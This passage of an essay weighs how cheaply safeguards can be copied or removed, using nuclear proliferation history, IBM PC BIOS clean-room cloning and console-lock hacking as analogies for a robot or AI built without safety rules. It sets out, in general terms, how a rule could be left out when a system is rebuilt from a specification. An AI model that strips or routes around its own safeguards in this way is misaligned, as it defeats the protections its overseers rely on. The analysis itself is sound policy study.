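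Knowing that something is possible also affects who tries. The Soviet government funded only a modest research effort until Hiroshima, then made the bomb a top priority. Many people in France thought that only a superpower could build one, until Britain did. Similarly, imitators in industry usually spend less than inventors, and in AI, rivals have often matched a leading model within months.

### Three physicists and a library

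By the early 1960s, American officials were worried about which country would be next to build nuclear weapons. They called it the "Nth country" because nobody knew how many there would be. In 1964, the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, began a secret experiment to find out whether a few capable physicists could design a credible nuclear weapon without access to classified information. The National Security Archive (2025), a research group that publishes declassified documents, has compiled what is known about the experiment.

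Livermore chose two young physicists with recent doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Nautilus, a science magazine, reports that the laboratory picked them because they knew so little about nuclear weapons. They could use published material and the laboratory's computers, but nothing classified. They had to communicate with their supervisors in writing, so that a supervisor's facial expression wouldn't give them a hint.

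The work took three person-years, spread over about three years. At the end, Dobson and Selden briefed officials around the country without knowing whether their design was any good. Eventually James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who had edited the report on the experiment, told them that the design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima.

Oppenheimer's 1942 estimate fits this experiment fairly well, though it was badly wrong about the size of Los Alamos. Dobson and his colleagues wrote that they had two advantages over the scientists at Los Alamos: they knew a bomb was possible, and they could read two decades of published research on explosives, nuclear physics and reactors.

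The three physicists never handled plutonium or made a component, though, and the test of their design was hypothetical. Frank doubted that just any three young physicists would have succeeded, and placed these three in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. On the other hand, they chose a difficult kind of bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem, and two reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results.

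The report on the experiment also estimated what a small country would have to pay for plutonium. The plant would cost about $60 million, and running it would take several hundred people and about $10 million a year. If each physicist cost $20,000 a year, the design cost $60,000, a thousandth of the price of the plant.

The plant would cost $160 million to build and run over ten years, about 7% of what the Manhattan Project spent, even before adjusting for inflation. But this estimate covers only one part of the work of making a bomb, and the people who made the estimate didn't have to do that work. The British and French programmes both needed far more than several hundred people.

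### Can anyone uninvent the bomb?

The strongest argument against the proverb is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi. Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not convey. In a newspaper article of the same year, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they compared this skill to riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions.

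Tacit knowledge is lost when people stop using it and teaching it to others, even if the written records survive. If designing and making nuclear weapons depends on tacit knowledge, and everyone stops for about two generations, the last people who know how will die. Their successors would still have the diagrams and reports, but these would not be enough to copy an earlier weapon. They would have to reinvent the missing skills, and there is no reason to think this would be easier than inventing them the first time.

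In that sense, MacKenzie and Spinardi argued, the world could partly "uninvent" nuclear weapons. They thought the need for tacit knowledge would act like friction, slowing work on a bomb without making it impossible. A government that had to start again would need time, staff and probably new plants, and other countries might notice before it finished.

Their evidence includes the history of Los Alamos and the countries that followed, and interviews with almost fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. The designers said that even the best computer models were only approximations, and that they relied on judgement acquired by working with experienced designers and seeing test results. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, adds that it takes about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a good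 weapons designer. Even at the height of the Cold War, the United States had only about fifty people with that level of skill.

The designers had a motive to say this, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests. But the minority who supported a ban also thought that judgement mattered. The United States had also stopped testing before, for about three years from 1958. Some of the older staff left, and those who remained came to trust their computer predictions more. When testing resumed, they found they had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

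The failures at Livermore are more ambiguous. It opened in 1952 as a rival to Los Alamos, with access to all of the older laboratory's documents, and its first two tests failed. One explosion was so weak that the tower holding the bomb remained standing. However, Livermore had deliberately tried something new, so the tests may have failed because its designers lacked skill or because the idea was bad.

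MacKenzie and Spinardi also had to explain why other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, even though most of those countries had little or no contact with experienced designers. They argue that these countries had spent years learning the skills for themselves. Pakistan reportedly received a proven design from China and still took several years to master it.

I can't use these histories to separate the skill from everything else a country needed at the same time, and MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this problem.

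Almost every programme had to produce fissile material while it was designing the bomb, so nobody knows how long the design alone would have taken. The time also depended on how urgently the government wanted a bomb and how much it would spend.

They give three further reasons for caution. People will remember that the bomb is possible, which encourages them to try and keep trying. Some of the necessary skills exist outside weapons programmes, particularly in civil nuclear power. And all the well-documented programmes were ambitious, so a team that wanted only a crude weapon might manage with much less. Former weapons designers have disagreed about how realistic this is.

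A country can buy machines that the Manhattan Project had to invent, but it may still need people with the old skills. Iraq bought specialised equipment from companies in at least seven countries and had plenty of computing power, but it still had no bomb by 1991, after about fifteen years of trying. MacKenzie attributes much of this to a shortage of skilled people, though an Israeli air raid had also destroyed Iraq's reactor in 1981.

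Dennis seems about right to conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge is a "show slower" rather than a "show stopper". It makes a programme fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. Ritchie (2023) argues in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* that lasting disarmament means dismantling the whole system around the weapons, including its materials and institutions, as well as letting the skills fade.

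### What Libya bought

Libya tried to avoid most of these difficulties by paying for foreign equipment and expertise. In 1973 it tried to buy uranium-enrichment equipment from a French company, but the French government blocked the sale. A foreign expert then worked on centrifuges, another way to enrich uranium, at a Libyan research centre in the 1980s. When the expert finished in 1992, Libya still could not produce a working centrifuge, according to NTI's *Libya Nuclear Overview*.

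In 1984 the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, who ran a smuggling network, offered to sell Libya centrifuges. The Libyans turned him down because they did not think they had the people or the money, the Los Angeles Times (2008) reports, citing an account by international inspectors. They made a deal in 1991. By 1997 they had 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for 200 more, and in 2002 they began to receive parts of a much larger order.

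American officials quoted in Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004) said the deal covered almost everything, including training on site. The UN's nuclear inspectors, the IAEA, found that Libya had also received documents on how to design and make a weapon. Libya paid about $100 million, roughly half a per cent of the Manhattan Project's cost in 1996 prices. But it never put any uranium into the centrifuges, and it gave up the programme in December 2003.

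In *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (War on the Rocks), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes that Libya had too few scientists, and that those it had often did not come to work. When expensive equipment broke, nobody knew how to repair it. Staff left other equipment in its packaging because they feared the unreliable electricity supply would damage it. Sand clogged the cooling pipes of the research reactor, and even the phones and photocopiers did not work.

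Libya's failure is weak evidence about the special skills of bomb designers, because its programme never got far enough to need them. It lacked technicians, reliable electricity and managers who knew what was going on. Braut-Hegghammer also argues that the bomb was never Gaddafi's top priority, according to VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna.

American officials were less dismissive of the programme. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), they said that one more large shipment would have given Libya everything it needed to start building bombs soon. They had some reason to make the programme sound dangerous, because they were celebrating their success in ending it. Even with all the equipment, Libya might still not have been able to use it. RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?* notes that people still disagree about what Khan's help would have been worth if Libya had carried on.

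### Which costs fall

A second team saves most by starting with less uncertainty. It knows that the bomb is possible, so it can persuade a government to pay, and it knows which approaches worked, so it doesn't have to try them all. It can also read what others have published. With these advantages, three clever young people could design a bomb by the 1960s, at least on paper.

A second team saves much less on materials and industry. Somebody still has to mine the uranium and build and run the plants. Skilled people are also expensive, because a new team has to train its own or recruit somebody else's. These costs can fall as ordinary industry improves, but Iraq and Libya both found the rest of the work harder than buying the equipment.

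If the American figures are a fair guide, a team that made only plutonium might have had an s of almost a half and a relative cost of a little over a half. That supports the proverb for rich, determined governments, but a saving of that size would be little help to a poor government or a criminal.

Most of the cost of a nuclear weapon lies in turning the design into a bomb. If a robot brain without safety rules also needed rare materials and vast factories, its builders would face the same costs. If it were mainly a matter of design, they could save far more, and if it were a computer program, they could steal a copy that already works.

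| | Manhattan Project | Soviet copy | Nth Country design | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | $2.2 billion | No comparable figure | Three person-years, for the design only | About $100 million to Khan's network |
| Time | About 3 years | 4 years | About 3 years | 12 years from the deal with Khan |
| People | 130,000 at peak | A new national industry | Three physicists | Too few specialists, many of them foreign |
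| What they already knew | Basic nuclear physics | The American design, and that it worked | Published research, and that a bomb was possible | Purchased plans and some training |
| Why they did it | To get a bomb before Germany | To end the American monopoly | To see whether a small country could | To get a bomb, though not as a top priority |
| Result and losses | Four bombs | A working bomb with minor differences | A credible design that nobody built | No bomb, and the money wasted |

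## The IBM PC: rebuilding a machine from its specification

Copying IBM's Personal Computer (PC) took only ordinary parts and one small program, whereas anyone who copies a nuclear weapon has to pay for reactors or enrichment plants. IBM owned the copyright in that program, so other companies wrote their own programs that did the same things. By 1986 they were selling considerably more of these computers than IBM was.

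IBM's rivals found a way to rebuild part of the PC without using the original, and someone who wanted a machine without its safeguards could use the same method. The PC had no safety rule to remove, though, and the barrier IBM's rivals faced was legal and commercial.

### One protected part

IBM announced the PC in August 1981, about a year after starting serious work on it. This was very fast for IBM. Bill Lowe, who led the early development, recalls in PBS's *The Television Program Transcripts* that the chairman thought anything at IBM would take four years and 300 people. Lowe's team saved time by buying most of the computer from other companies, including a processor from Intel and an operating system from Microsoft.

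The team also had recent experience designing a small business computer. The engineer David Bradley told Thomsen in *IBM PC*, a 2021 interview, that the team began with 12 engineers in September 1980 and had grown to about 400 people by mid-1981.

IBM wanted other companies to make software and add-on cards for the PC. Bradley (1990) explained in Byte magazine that the team had decided from the start to publish details of how everything connected. IBM put these details in a technical manual that anyone could read. Hackaday's *Clone Wars* (2026) suggests that IBM was also careless because it didn't expect much from the PC. IBM originally estimated sales of only 250,000 machines over five years.

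IBM owned only one important part of the PC, the BIOS (basic input/output system), an 8-kilobyte program stored on a chip. The BIOS starts the machine and does small jobs for other programs, such as reading the keyboard or sending a character to the printer. Programs written for the PC relied on it to respond in exactly the right way. A rival could easily buy the same processor as IBM, but without an equivalent BIOS its computer would not run the software that customers wanted.

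This is one reason why Don Estridge, who created the PC, was confident about such an open design, according to *The Man Who Beat IBM* (Edwards, 2025). IBM also printed the complete BIOS code in its manual, which the journalist Robert Cringely calls a trap in *Clones*, a chapter of a history of the industry. Any rival that had read the manual would find it hard to claim that its own BIOS was developed independently of IBM's.

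Bradley, who wrote the BIOS, said instead that the team published the code because it had no time to write a better manual, and only later thought of the BIOS as protection. He was not one of the executives and may not have known all their reasons. But if they did intend the published code as a trap, escaping it cost little.

### Companies that copied the code

Copying IBM's BIOS was the quickest way to get a compatible one. C, as defined earlier, was close to zero, so only the expected penalty could deter anyone from copying it.

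Franklin, which made cheap versions of the Apple II computer, incurred a large penalty of this kind. *Send in the Clones*, a history of clone makers, describes how Franklin copied Apple's built-in software so completely that it included the bugs and the programmers' hidden messages. Franklin admitted this, but argued that copyright did not cover code on a chip because people couldn't reasonably read it. A lower court sided with Franklin twice, and Franklin's computers sold very well in the meantime. An appeals court overturned the decision in August 1983, and the following January Franklin agreed to stop using Apple's code.

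After that, companies that copied IBM's BIOS had little chance of winning in court. IBM sued two of them, Eagle and Corona, in 1984, and both settled, according to Tech Insider's *IBM Competitors Scramble to Produce Clones of Firm's Personal Computer AT*, a 1985 news report. *Send in the Clones* says that IBM needed only a day to sue them and force their machines off the market.

Copyright law was therefore the main protection for the BIOS. Bradley estimated that the published manual saved a rival only about two months, so keeping the code secret would not have delayed rivals much. A government willing to ignore American copyright could have had a working BIOS for little more than the price of the manual.

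### How a clean room works

Copyright covers the particular code somebody wrote, but it doesn't stop other people from writing their own code to do the same job. So a rival could legally make a compatible BIOS as long as its programmers didn't copy IBM's, but it might have to prove this to a judge. Two programs that do the same small jobs on the same processor may well have some lines in common, and a programmer who has read the original can't easily show that those lines didn't come from memory.

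The solution is to have one group of people read the original and another group write the new program. Programmers call this a clean room. It works like this:

1. An engineer studies the original BIOS and writes a specification of what it does. For every request that a program can make, the specification gives the correct response, but it contains none of IBM's code.
2. A lawyer checks the specification, and the engineer who wrote it takes no further part.
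3. The company finds programmers who have never seen IBM's code. The lawyer questions them about this and warns them that they could lose their jobs for lying.
4. These programmers write a new BIOS from the specification alone, without talking to anyone who has read the original.
5. The company tests the new BIOS with existing software, and the programmers correct it until it behaves like IBM's.

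One line of the specification might require the BIOS to report a capital A when the user holds down Shift and presses A. The programmers decide how to make that happen. If some of their code matches IBM's, it must be a coincidence, because they have never seen IBM's code.

A clean room does not protect against patents, which cover an invention even if somebody else thinks of it independently. IBM had about 11 patents on the PC, and Bradley considered them much stronger protection than the BIOS. But in the early 1980s IBM licensed its patents cheaply to almost anyone, which Bradley connected with a long antitrust case over its larger computers. It only began charging clone makers much more later in the decade. So the BIOS was the main obstacle for clone makers largely because IBM's patents were so cheap to license.

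### Compaq and Phoenix

Three former Texas Instruments managers founded Compaq in Houston in February 1982. They wanted to make a portable computer that could run all the software written for the PC, and they announced it that November.

Cringely reports that the BIOS took 15 senior programmers several months and cost $1 million. The PBS programme gives the same figures, but Cringely presented it, so it is not independent confirmation. In Internet History Podcast's *An Interview With Compaq Co-Founder and CEO Rod Canion*, Canion remembers a much smaller operation, in which one person read IBM's code and wrote the specification, and a second wrote the new program. The podcast gives the time as nine months.

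Perhaps two people did the central work and the others tested it. *Send in the Clones* also says there were 15 programmers, and that they went through the thirty biggest PC programs one at a time, working out by trial and error what each needed from the BIOS. The spreadsheet Lotus 1-2-3 and Microsoft Flight Simulator gave them the most trouble.

Compaq may have spent far more effort on its BIOS than IBM had. IBM recruited Bradley to write the original, and the whole computer was ready within a year. If 15 people worked on Compaq's version for six months, they put in seven or eight person-years, so the relative cost of this one part could easily have been above 1. Compaq had to match exactly the behavior that Bradley had been free to choose, within limits set by Microsoft.

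The work was still well worth paying for. Compaq sold 47,000 or 53,000 computers in its first year, depending on the source, and most accounts put its sales at $111 million. The BIOS therefore cost about $20 for each computer sold that year. Each computer cost $3,590, according to the Computer History Museum's *Compaq Portable*. Compaq had raised nearly $25 million from investors, as Entrepreneur's *Joseph R. "Rod" Canion* reports, so the BIOS took about 4% of that money. Most of the rest presumably went on making and selling computers.

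Other companies soon had an even cheaper option. Phoenix Technologies, a Boston software company, developed its own clean-room BIOS between 1983 and early 1984, according to History of Information's *Phoenix Technologies Produces the First Commercially Available IBM PC Compatible ROM Bios*. It used programming talent from outside the field of Intel processors to make it especially hard for anyone to allege copying. Accounts differ on whether one person or several wrote the code, and no reliable figure exists for what it cost Phoenix.

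Phoenix sold its BIOS to anyone who wanted to build a compatible computer. Cringely gives the price as $25 a chip; Compaq had spent 40,000 times as much. Phoenix also offered its customers insurance in case IBM sued them, which reduced their expected penalty. By 1987 dozens of companies, including Hewlett-Packard and AT&T, had used Phoenix's BIOS to enter the market, according to a magazine report quoted in Kaypro Journal's *PC BIOS*. This is much like the earlier example in which engineers unlock a robot and publish their method, except that Phoenix charged its customers and stayed within the law.

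### IBM loses control of the PC

The clones didn't hurt IBM's sales at first. Cringely reports that IBM sold 538,000 personal computers in 1983 and 1,375,000 in 1984. Its share of the market peaked at between 40% and 50% in the early 1980s. By 1986 IBM's sales were flat or falling, and the clones had overtaken them.

In 1984, IBM tried to stay ahead with a faster computer, the PC AT. Compaq copied it in six months and shipped 10,000 machines while IBM was still dealing with faulty disk drives. Chips & Technologies, a start-up that had raised only $3 million, then designed a set of five chips that replaced 63 of the chips in the AT. Other manufacturers could use the set to build a compatible machine for less than it cost IBM.

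In 1987 IBM introduced the PS/2 range, whose design it controlled much more tightly. Edwards writes that Lowe telephoned Canion the following year and offered Compaq special access to the new technology if it abandoned a plan to keep the older design as an open standard. Canion refused, and Compaq and eight other companies went ahead with the plan. Tech Monitor reported that IBM eventually licensed its own BIOS to any company that wanted it, with Phoenix handling the sales.

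IBM's decline had other causes besides the new BIOS programs. The company was slow and had high overheads, and Microsoft was free to sell the operating system to everyone else. But the clone makers could not have taken advantage of this without a legal BIOS.

### What imitation usually costs

People remember the PC clones because they succeeded, which makes them a poor guide to the usual cost of copying. In *Imitation Costs and Patents*, Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981) studied 48 products from the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries, chosen more or less at random from those that major companies in the north-eastern United States had recently introduced.

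In *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation*, Mansfield defines imitation cost as everything a company would have to spend to put its own version on sale legally, from research and prototypes to factory equipment and the start of marketing. If the original had a patent, this included the cost of inventing a way around it. Imitation time ran from the start of the imitator's research to the day its product went on sale. The researchers compared these figures with the innovator's own cost and time. Rivals had already imitated 34 of the products, and for the other 14 the researchers used detailed estimates from the innovators.

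On average, imitation cost about 65% as much as innovation and took about 70% as long. But for about half of the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as innovation. For about half, it took either less than 40% as long as innovation or longer than innovation.

For about one product in seven, imitation was no cheaper than innovation, even though the imitators were not making something better. In many of these cases, the innovator had learned things its patents did not reveal, through long experience of making similar products. Some of this was probably tacit knowledge, like the skills that new nuclear powers had to learn for themselves.

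Patents made less difference than one might expect. Rivals imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years. The companies estimated that a patent raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, and by about 30% for drugs. Mansfield (1984), in *R&D and Innovation*, shows that a patent at least doubled the estimated cost for six of 33 products. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the innovator would have had to disclose its secrets.

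Copying is not always cheap. A typical imitator saved about a third of the original cost, and some saved nothing.

These figures probably overstate the cost for someone who ignores the law, since a thief does not have to invent a way around a patent. They also come from the imitators the researchers happened to find, whereas a safeguard has to withstand the cheapest capable team. Most of the products also needed some kind of factory, while Phoenix only had to write its program once.

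### Leaving a rule out

Compaq wanted its BIOS to do everything IBM's did, but it could have chosen to leave something out. If IBM's BIOS had blocked any program that IBM had not approved, much as games consoles have locks that restrict their owners, the engineer who wrote the specification could have omitted that rule. The programmers would then have written a BIOS without it, perhaps without ever learning that the original had it.

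Someone writing a new program could have left the rule out without finding it in IBM's code or working out how to disable it safely. This would have been just as easy even if IBM had tangled the rule up with the rest of its code.

Asimov's Dr Gerrigel could accept all this and still insist that a robot brain without the Laws needs a new theory, because builders who have a specification must still work out how to meet it. Working that out for the BIOS was tedious but routine for a good programmer. A robot's specification might include "understand spoken orders", and a team that didn't already know how to achieve that could spend decades on it.

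A specification can also leave out too much. When Franklin wrote its own software for its Apple II clones, the new machines ran fewer programs than the old ones because third-party programs relied on quirks in Apple's code, including how long each operation took. No maker of Apple II clones ever reproduced all of these quirks legally, and Franklin gave up within a few years. But Franklin needed a nearly perfect match because its customers wanted to run Apple's software. Someone who wants a robot that will obey any order can accept small differences in its other behavior.

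| | IBM PC | Compaq's BIOS | Phoenix's BIOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | No reliable figure | About $1 million | No reliable figure, but $25 a chip for customers |
| Time | About a year | Up to nine months | Between 1983 and early 1984 |
| People | 12 engineers at first, about 400 people by mid-1981 | 15 programmers, or two in Canion's account | At least one programmer, and others to write the specification |
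| What they already knew | How to build a similar business computer | How the PC and its software behaved | The same, and that Compaq had succeeded |
| Why they did it | To compete with Apple and other makers | To sell a portable that ran PC software | To sell the BIOS to other manufacturers |
| Result and losses | A very popular computer that IBM soon lost control of | A compatible computer with no important abilities lost | Dozens of new competitors for IBM, with no important abilities lost |

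## Game consoles: locks that fell and locks that held

The companies that cloned the IBM PC had no lock to defeat, because IBM let its computer run any program. A games console is also a computer, but its maker builds it to refuse some of its owner's orders. It runs games the maker has approved, but won't run copied games or programs the owner wrote. This makes it a close real-world counterpart to a robot with the First Law. Customers keep it at home for years and can take it apart, and some want to remove the rule.

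The rule protects money, though, rather than people. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), in its account of a talk by the Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, explains that makers often sell consoles for less than they cost to build and earn the money back on games. Console security is meant to guard against the owner, whereas security on an ordinary computer protects the owner from strangers.

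### How a chain of trust works

Most modern consoles enforce the rule with a chain of trust. A lecture from the University of Texas at Austin describes the aim as using hardware and cryptography to make sure a system starts in a known, good state.

The chain depends on digital signatures. The maker has two matching keys, which are very large numbers. It keeps one, the private key, secret and uses it to calculate a signature for each program it approves. The console contains the other, the public key, which it can use to check a signature but not to produce one. If somebody changes even one character of the program, the signature no longer matches.

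When the owner switches the console on, this happens:

1. The processor runs a very small program that the factory fixed permanently in a chip.
2. This program checks the signature on a second, larger program. If the signature is wrong, the console stops.
3. The second program checks the operating system in the same way.
4. The operating system checks each game before running it.

Every program except the first has therefore passed a check. Nothing checks the first one, so the whole chain depends on that program being correct and on nobody being able to replace it. The maker can't replace it either, so a mistake in it stays in every console already sold.

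A chain of trust is not entangled with the console's abilities. The games would run just as well without the checks, so anyone who finds a way to skip the checks gets a fully working console.

### Four months for the first Xbox

Microsoft launched the Xbox in late 2001, after investing about a billion dollars in it. *Playstation 3 Hacking* (Steil, 2010) compares how long the locks on a dozen or so devices lasted, and lists four months for the Xbox. Michael Steil was one of the programmers who wanted to run Linux, a free operating system, on the Xbox.

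*About Hacking The Xbox* (Peter, 2003) recounts that Andrew Huang, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did much of the early work while taking a break from his doctoral thesis. Huang's paper for MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, *Keeping Secrets in Hardware* (2002), described how Microsoft had hidden the first link of the chain inside a chip and put a decoy elsewhere. The chain relied on a secret key that was the same in every Xbox (The Register, *MIT grad student shows how to read Xbox security key*), so anyone who learned the key from one console had it for all of them, a class break like that of the hotel locks that one card can open.

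Huang's hack was also cheap. A reader who commented on Steil's article said that Huang's equipment cost less than $200 and that he destroyed only one console. Another reader objected that the university had provided expensive equipment. If $200 is right, the relative cost was 0.0000002. Adding an invented figure of $20,000 for several months of a student's time raises it to only about 0.00002.

Huang told the podcast Darknet Diaries that the Xbox was obviously a PC inside, and that wanting to run one's own programs on it was "just a natural impulse". Huang's reason for hacking the console had nothing to do with copied games.

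Microsoft made the lock on its next console, the Xbox 360 of 2005, much harder to break and easier to repair. The lock lasted 12 months by Steil's count. Felix Domke and some colleagues then found a flaw that would let owners run their own software, but they told Microsoft, which fixed it before they published the details in 2007. In a comment under *Bluehat07 @ Microsoft* (bunniestudios, 2007), a post on his blog, Huang wrote that owners would eventually need one Xbox 360 for playing online and another for their own programs. Owners who kept the lock open by refusing updates lost the online service. Microsoft could tie the lock to something owners wanted, even though it could not tie it to the console's ability to run games.

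Steil's figure of 12 months omits an important earlier break, in which pirates altered the Xbox 360's disc drive to accept copied games but left the main lock intact.

Fixes did less to protect Nintendo's Wii, which came out in 2006 and was hacked within a month. Fail0verflow, a group that included people who had helped hack the Wii, gave the figures in a conference talk, *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail* (2010). Nintendo had issued nine updates, and the speakers thought that eight were attempts to close holes. But they estimated that Nintendo had built 30 million of its 73 million consoles before it fixed one important mistake. About a million people, or 1.4% of owners, had installed the group's software for running unapproved programs, and a handful of people had done the difficult part for all of them.

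### The PlayStation 3 and the loss of Linux

Sony let owners of the PlayStation 3 (PS3) install Linux from the day it went on sale in 2006. It still restricted what Linux could do, particularly with graphics. For more than three years, nobody broke the console's lock. Then Sony changed its mind:

- In September 2009 it began selling a slimmer PS3 without the Linux option.
- In January 2010 George Hotz, already well known for work on the iPhone, got past one layer of the console's security.
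- In April 2010 Sony issued an update that removed Linux from older consoles too. Owners who refused it could no longer play online.
- In August 2010 an Australian company announced a commercial device that let the console run copied games and unapproved programs.
- In December 2010 fail0verflow presented a much more complete break.
- A few days later Hotz published the console's root key, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cryptography fail for Sony Playstation 3* (2011). Anyone could now sign a program as if Sony had approved it.

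Steil appeared at fail0verflow's talk to argue that this was no coincidence. Steil said that the people with the skill to break a console mostly want to run their own software, and PS3 owners could already do that until Sony closed the console. The lock had lasted only 12 months from that day, the same as the Xbox 360's. Steil had been making the general argument since 2007 under the slogan "Linux is inevitable", and thought that the PS3 might never have fallen if Sony had left Linux alone.

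The speakers listed several good features of Sony's security but described its hard drive protection as practically useless, so the quality of the security probably doesn't explain why it lasted three years. The Nintendo GameCube is a similar case. Steil called its security rather weak, yet it lasted 12 months, apparently because the people who might have broken it were busy with the Xbox.

But the first people to break the PS3 thoroughly were selling a product, and Steil admitted that piracy seemed to be a key motive. Several readers thought he had underestimated pirates. One pointed out that a company needs months to find a flaw, develop a product and arrange to sell it, so this one may have started before Sony removed Linux from the older consoles. Sony had also supported Linux on the PlayStation 2, and people still played copied games on it. Another reader said that Hotz had used the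 Linux option to find a way in. If so, the option made the lock easier to attack, though it also gave people less reason to try.

The researchers also had a reason to favor the theory, since they wanted makers to open their consoles. GamesIndustry.biz's *Hackers destroy PS3 security in response to OtherOS removal* reported that fail0verflow gave the loss of Linux as its motive. Five years later, in *Console Hacking 2015*, the group conceded that practically the only people who had used its PS3 work were interested in piracy.

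Steil could still be right, because the few people who can break a console may want something different from the many who later use their methods. A maker that gives the skilled people what they want could delay the break for everyone, even if most owners only want free games. But the PS3 is only one console, and Steil told the audience that "correlation is not causation". Removing Linux probably made the break happen sooner, but nobody can tell by how much.

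In Asimov's novel, Gerrigel thinks that nobody would care to build a robot without the Laws. Similarly, the people who could have broken the PS3's locks may not have cared to for three years, but only because Sony was giving them most of what they wanted. They began to care soon after Sony took that away.

### Twelve years for the Xbox One

Microsoft's Tony Chen says he began working on Xbox security in 2011 and designed the next console's protection with Microsoft's hardware team and the chip maker AMD. They assumed that the owner could read or imitate every part of the machine except the inside of the main processor. They therefore had to treat everything outside the processor as untrusted, including the memory and the disc drive, which had been the weak point of the Xbox 360.

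According to 3mdeb, Chen's team also required that an attack cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that breaking the lock would cost a pirate more than it saved. The team didn't try to stop people who would spend thousands of dollars on the equipment that chip manufacturers use.

The design also limited what an attacker could gain from a single flaw. According to the abstract of the RE//verse conference talk *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and could replace it. Someone who broke one version could not use that to run later updates or games. Microsoft could also repair flaws easily, except in the first program, which was fixed in the chip.

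The Xbox One went on sale in November 2013. Almost six years later, when Chen (2019) gave the talk *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* at a Microsoft security conference, nobody had managed to play copied games on it. Chen said people had eventually done so on every earlier console since the first Atari. The talk also claimed that nobody had played copied games on Sony's PlayStation 4. This is doubtful, because Fail0verflow had shown Linux running on one at the end of 2015, and other groups had also broken into its operating system.

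Microsoft also gave Xbox One owners a legal way to run their own software. It had promised this in August 2013, before the console went on sale, according to Windows Central's *Xbox Dev Mode turns any Xbox One console into a development kit* (2016), but did not release a preview until March 2016. MCV's *Early preview build of Dev Mode out now* reported that programs in this developer mode could at first use only 448 megabytes of the console's 8 gigabytes of memory, and that Microsoft planned to raise the limit to one gigabyte.

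Huang had urged Microsoft to do something like this in 2007. He and Domke had a long talk with its security engineers about separating the protection against piracy from the rule against people's own programs, so that hobbyists and pirates would no longer be trying to defeat the same lock. Microsoft's own announcement of developer mode, *Xbox Talks UWP, Gaming on Windows 10, and Xbox Dev Mode* (Tuttle, 2016), doesn't show that the talk led to it. The announcement presents the mode as a way to help people develop games and apps, and does not mention hackers.

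Developer mode may have helped the lock last. Kotaku's *The ‘Unhackable’ Xbox One Has Finally Been Hacked, 12 Years After Release* (2026) reports a suggestion that it removed the main reason for breaking the console, since it let owners run emulators, programs that play games made for older machines. The lock may also have lasted because the PlayStation 4 outsold the Xbox One by two to one, which made the PlayStation a more attractive target. Most of the Xbox One's games were also available on PCs, in better quality, as 3DTested's *Microsoft’s ‘unhackable’ Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'* (2026) points out, so pirates could copy the PC versions instead.

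The dates suggest that the lock itself was a large part of why the Xbox One stayed secure. The console had no developer mode for its first 28 months, which is seven times as long as the first Xbox went unhacked and more than twice as long as the Xbox 360 did. Microsoft's promise of such a mode may have persuaded some hobbyists to wait, but it gave pirates no reason to. Developer mode never ran copied games, so anyone who wanted to play them on an Xbox One had the same motive to break the lock in 2023 as in 2013. A student broke the first Xbox's security within months. With much better engineering, Microsoft kept everyone out of the Xbox One for over twelve years, as far as anybody has shown publicly.

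In March 2026 the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen finally presented a way past the Xbox One's hardware defences. TechSpot (2026) calls this the first public, reproducible breach of them, though someone may have done it earlier and kept quiet. Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived, Xbox One Receives Its First Major Hack* (2026) explains that Microsoft can't repair the flaw with an update because it is in code fixed in the chip.

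The Xbox One hack affects only the original 2013 model. Kotaku notes that the later Xbox One S and Xbox One X are still secure for now, and *Hardening With Hardware* (Weston, 2018), a Microsoft presentation, lists extra protection against physical attacks among the One X's features. Each owner also has to alter the console's hardware, which Kotaku expects will put many people off. So unlike the hotel card or the published PS3 key, the method still takes effort for each console.

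Gaasedelen's reason for breaking the lock is a problem for anyone who relies on a lack of motive to keep a lock safe. The abstract of the talk ends with the remark that "unhackable" had come to sound like a challenge. Ten years after Microsoft had given hobbyists a legal alternative, the lock's reputation for lasting had given people a new reason to break it, an example of the human curiosity that Asimov's detective described.

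Twelve years was probably long enough for Microsoft, because it had replaced the Xbox One with a new console in 2020 and few people were still buying games for the old one. A robot that could kill people would be just as dangerous after twelve years as when it was new.

### The law against breaking locks

American law tries to add a legal penalty to the money and effort needed to break a lock. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), passed in 1998, forbids people to circumvent a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, such as a game, or to make or sell tools designed for that purpose. The law has exceptions, including some for security research and for making programs work together, and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary ones every three years.

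A company can claim between $200 and $2,500 in damages for each act or device. People who break the law wilfully to make money also risk up to five years in prison and a $500,000 fine for a first offence.

Sellers risk far more from these penalties than owners do. Someone who sells 10,000 devices could owe between $2 million and $25 million. An owner who alters one console at home could owe at most $2,500 and is very unlikely to get caught. If the chance is one in a thousand, the expected penalty is at most $2.50. The criminal penalties don't apply to a hobbyist who makes no money from it.

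Courts have punished some sellers heavily. Gary Bowser was sentenced to 40 months in prison in 2022 for his part in a business that sold devices for altering consoles. Rhysider, the host of Darknet Diaries, later interviewed him.

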